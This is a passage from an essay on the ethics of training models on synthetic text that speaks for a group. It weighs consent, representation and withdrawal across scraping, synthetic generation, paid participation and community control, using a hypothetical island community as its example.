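Their second worry is about consent. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies that collected data deceptively delete both the data and the models trained on it. These cases have usually depended on whether people properly consented. Whitney and Norman argue that synthetic data weakens this tool, because records may no longer connect a model to the people whose data was used to develop it. Their example is the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system falsely flagged people in some protected groups as likely criminals. The system had learned from shop camera footage of people who never consented. If it had learned from synthetic faces, the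 regulator could have argued only that its use was unfair, and probably only after the harm had occurred.

This legal argument is untested, and Whitney and Norman note that the settlements leave the limits of the regulator's powers unclear. It also fits opinions less well than faces, since no single islander owns the view that rents will rise. But the islanders a generator writes are still based on text from real people, and none of those people could find their contribution in the result or ask for it to be removed.

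### The case for speaking anyway

The best argument for letting a model speak for a group is that some groups would otherwise have no voice. In *Democracy within, justice without*, Salkin (2021) defends "informal political representatives", people who speak for a group although nobody elected or formally selected them. She argues that such representation can be a "political lifeline" for oppressed and marginalised groups, which often have little influence over lawmakers. It can draw attention to interests that officials neglect and make an overlooked group visible.

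Sometimes members of a group can't safely speak for themselves. In *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, from the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, Salkin gives the examples of undocumented Americans, who risk deportation, and scholars in repressive states, who risk prison. Outsiders may even have a duty to help give such people a voice.

Alcoff also argues against always refusing to speak for others. Someone who refuses may lose a chance to oppose an injustice, and may be refusing mainly to avoid criticism. Speaking only for one's own group isn't an easy solution either, because groups rarely have clear boundaries.

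A developer is even less able than a person to avoid speaking for a group. An assistant will answer questions about islanders based on its earlier training text, whether or not anyone has written demonstrations for it. If the developer refuses to make examples, the assistant will keep portraying islanders the way it learned to from that text.

Asking members to speak for their group also has problems. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò thinks the practice caricatures marginalised people and gives disproportionate power to the elites among them (Jacobin, *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò*, 2022). In an essay for The Philosopher, he writes that appeals to "listen to the most affected" have seldom led anyone to call refugee camps. More often, they give authority to whoever in the room best fits the social category, regardless of what that person knows or has done. According to Stanford University, Salkin adds that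 expecting members to explain their group can burden them unfairly and may imply that they all share one essential identity.

Two other replies are more practical. The first is that simulated people can take on work that would distress real ones. Agnew and colleagues quote a proposal to use them in experiments on what to say to someone who is suicidal, and concede that the models' technical faults don't defeat this argument. The second is that models can supplement human participants, which *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) accepts even though it rejects replacing them. Wang and colleagues likewise see a possible case for simulation in pilot studies, in studies where the cost of recruiting people is prohibitive, and in studies with distressing material.

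### When nobody reads the examples

These replies mostly concern speeches, books and research, which other people can read and dispute. Training examples differ in this respect, and some of the replies apply to them better than others do.

In Salkin's account, an audience makes someone a representative by treating them as one. At an exposition in Atlanta in 1895, Booker T. Washington told white Southerners that they could count on the "patient, sympathetic help of my race". No Black electorate had chosen him, but Rufus Bullock, a former governor of Georgia, had introduced him as a representative, and the audience accepted him as one. Even W. E. B. Du Bois, one of his most persistent critics, described him as the recognised spokesman of ten million people. Salkin is writing about people, but users could treat a student model's answers in the same way, even if the developer adds a disclaimer.

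Du Bois could dispute Washington's speech because it was public, but islanders can't do the same with a demonstration in a private dataset. They may come across the student's answers and complain, but they can't tell from an answer which of 10,000 examples shaped it. The developer could publish the examples, as NVIDIA does with its personas, which is how outside researchers found errors in the personas' occupations. Publication gives members some power only if they hear about it and the developer acts on what they say.

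Salkin's defence also has conditions that a generator can't meet. Representatives have duties about how they treat and consult the people they represent, as well as duties to advance those people's aims. When these conflict, the duties about treatment and consultation normally take priority. A developer could consult the islanders, but would then have much less need to generate answers for them.

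The argument that a group would otherwise be missing from the training data is weak when the developer has nothing but the group's name. The generator's examples add no knowledge of the group and may only make the student model more confident in what it already assumes. The argument is much stronger for people who can't safely speak in public. An organisation that works with undocumented migrants could collect their accounts, have a model reword them to hide who is speaking, and let the migrants approve the results. The examples would then still come from real members of the group.

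Sparing people distress is a good reason to have a model label thousands of abusive messages when the aim isn't to capture the group's perspective, but a poor reason to have it invent an answer about surviving an assault, because the model lacks the experience that answer depends on. Some survivors also want to speak, and a developer who decides that the subject is too painful for them takes that choice away. The developer could instead ask for volunteers and let them stop at any time.

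Supplementing people's answers with simulated ones is easier to defend in research than in training. A researcher can keep the two apart, but supervised fine-tuning learns from the combined set. Suppose 50 residents write one demonstration each, split 60–40 against the ships, and a generator adds 5,000 that split 90–10. The combined set is then 89.7% against, almost the same as without the residents. Giving the two sources equal weight would still leave it at 75%. It would be safer to use the generator before the residents answer, for example to draft questions and test their wording.

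Alcoff's argument against staying silent still holds, but it doesn't justify speaking without accountability. She says speakers should examine why they want to speak, consider how their position affects what they say, take responsibility for what they say, and look at its effects. A developer can't assess those effects without finding out what happens to the islanders.

### Real text has a cost too

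Using members' own words avoids the invented "we", but members may not have agreed to this use, even if their posts are public. Ziems and colleagues observe that many people don't know that their online writing trains models. Whitney and Norman cite an argument that people make information public with a particular context in mind, and that a developer usually can't tell from the text how far their permission extends. Members of an eating-disorder forum like the one He and colleagues used may be writing for others in recovery, with no thought of training a model.

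Collecting data can also do harm after the data leaves the forum. Whitney and Norman warn that making disadvantaged communities more visible, even to help them, often exposes them to surveillance and to other people's decisions about them.

Some communities refuse all data collection. Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves, which includes being able to say no. Whitney and Norman credit the movement behind it with effectively resisting categories imposed by outsiders. Synthetic writing could make a refusal meaningless, because a developer can ask a generator to write as the community anyway. If the community objects to outsiders representing it, and not just to the copying of its words, synthetic writing goes against its wishes as much as scraping would. The developer could instead train the student to say that it doesn't speak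 for the community and to direct users to what the community has chosen to publish.

### Four ways to get a group's examples

The table compares scraping, synthetic writing that a model produces from a group's label, paid participation and community control. Community control would let a body that answers to the community decide what data to collect, who may use it and for how long.

| Arrangement | Consent | Accuracy | Power to withdraw |
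|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping posts | Usually none for this purpose | Real opinions, but only from people who post | Members can delete a post, but not the copies or the trained model |
| Synthetic writing | None | Relies on what the generator already associates with the group | None, because no member has a contribution to remove |
| Paid participation | Each participant agrees, but the group doesn't | Real answers, if recruitment reaches a fair range of members | Depends on the contract, and is difficult after training |
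| Community control | The community sets the terms, and members can still decline | Potentially the best, if dissenters can take part | Strongest, if the agreement covers trained models |

Paying people to participate is the easiest improvement on scraping, but their consent doesn't cover the rest of the group. Whitney and Norman cite Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum's warning of a "tyranny of the minority", in which information that a few people volunteer reveals the same things about many others. If 50 islanders agree to train a student model, its answers will include claims about all the other islanders too.

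How easily people can withdraw their answers depends partly on the technique. Removing one resident's answers from a fine-tuned model generally requires retraining it, and the developer has to know which examples came from that resident. A system like Spica, which retrieves examples when a user asks a question, can stop using an answer as soon as someone deletes it. A community that is unsure about taking part therefore has a reason to prefer retrieval, even if fine-tuning would match its opinions more closely.

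A community can use a language model to write examples and still control the process. Whitney and Norman suggest that groups could make synthetic data about themselves, which would let islanders write the instructions, reject bad examples and keep real people's identities private. They leave open how this would work in practice, and cite research that found two barriers to participation: commercial AI laboratories' profit motive and worries about exploitation. A small community may also lack the time or money to run such a project.

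Someone also has to exercise that control. If the island council approves the examples, its majority could remove those that express the views of the 40% who want the ships, and the mayor is unlikely to approve the example about the pier contract. Táíwò's warning about elites applies here as much as it does to a developer's choice of spokesperson. Residents who disagree with the council would need their own way to add examples and to object to the ones it approves.
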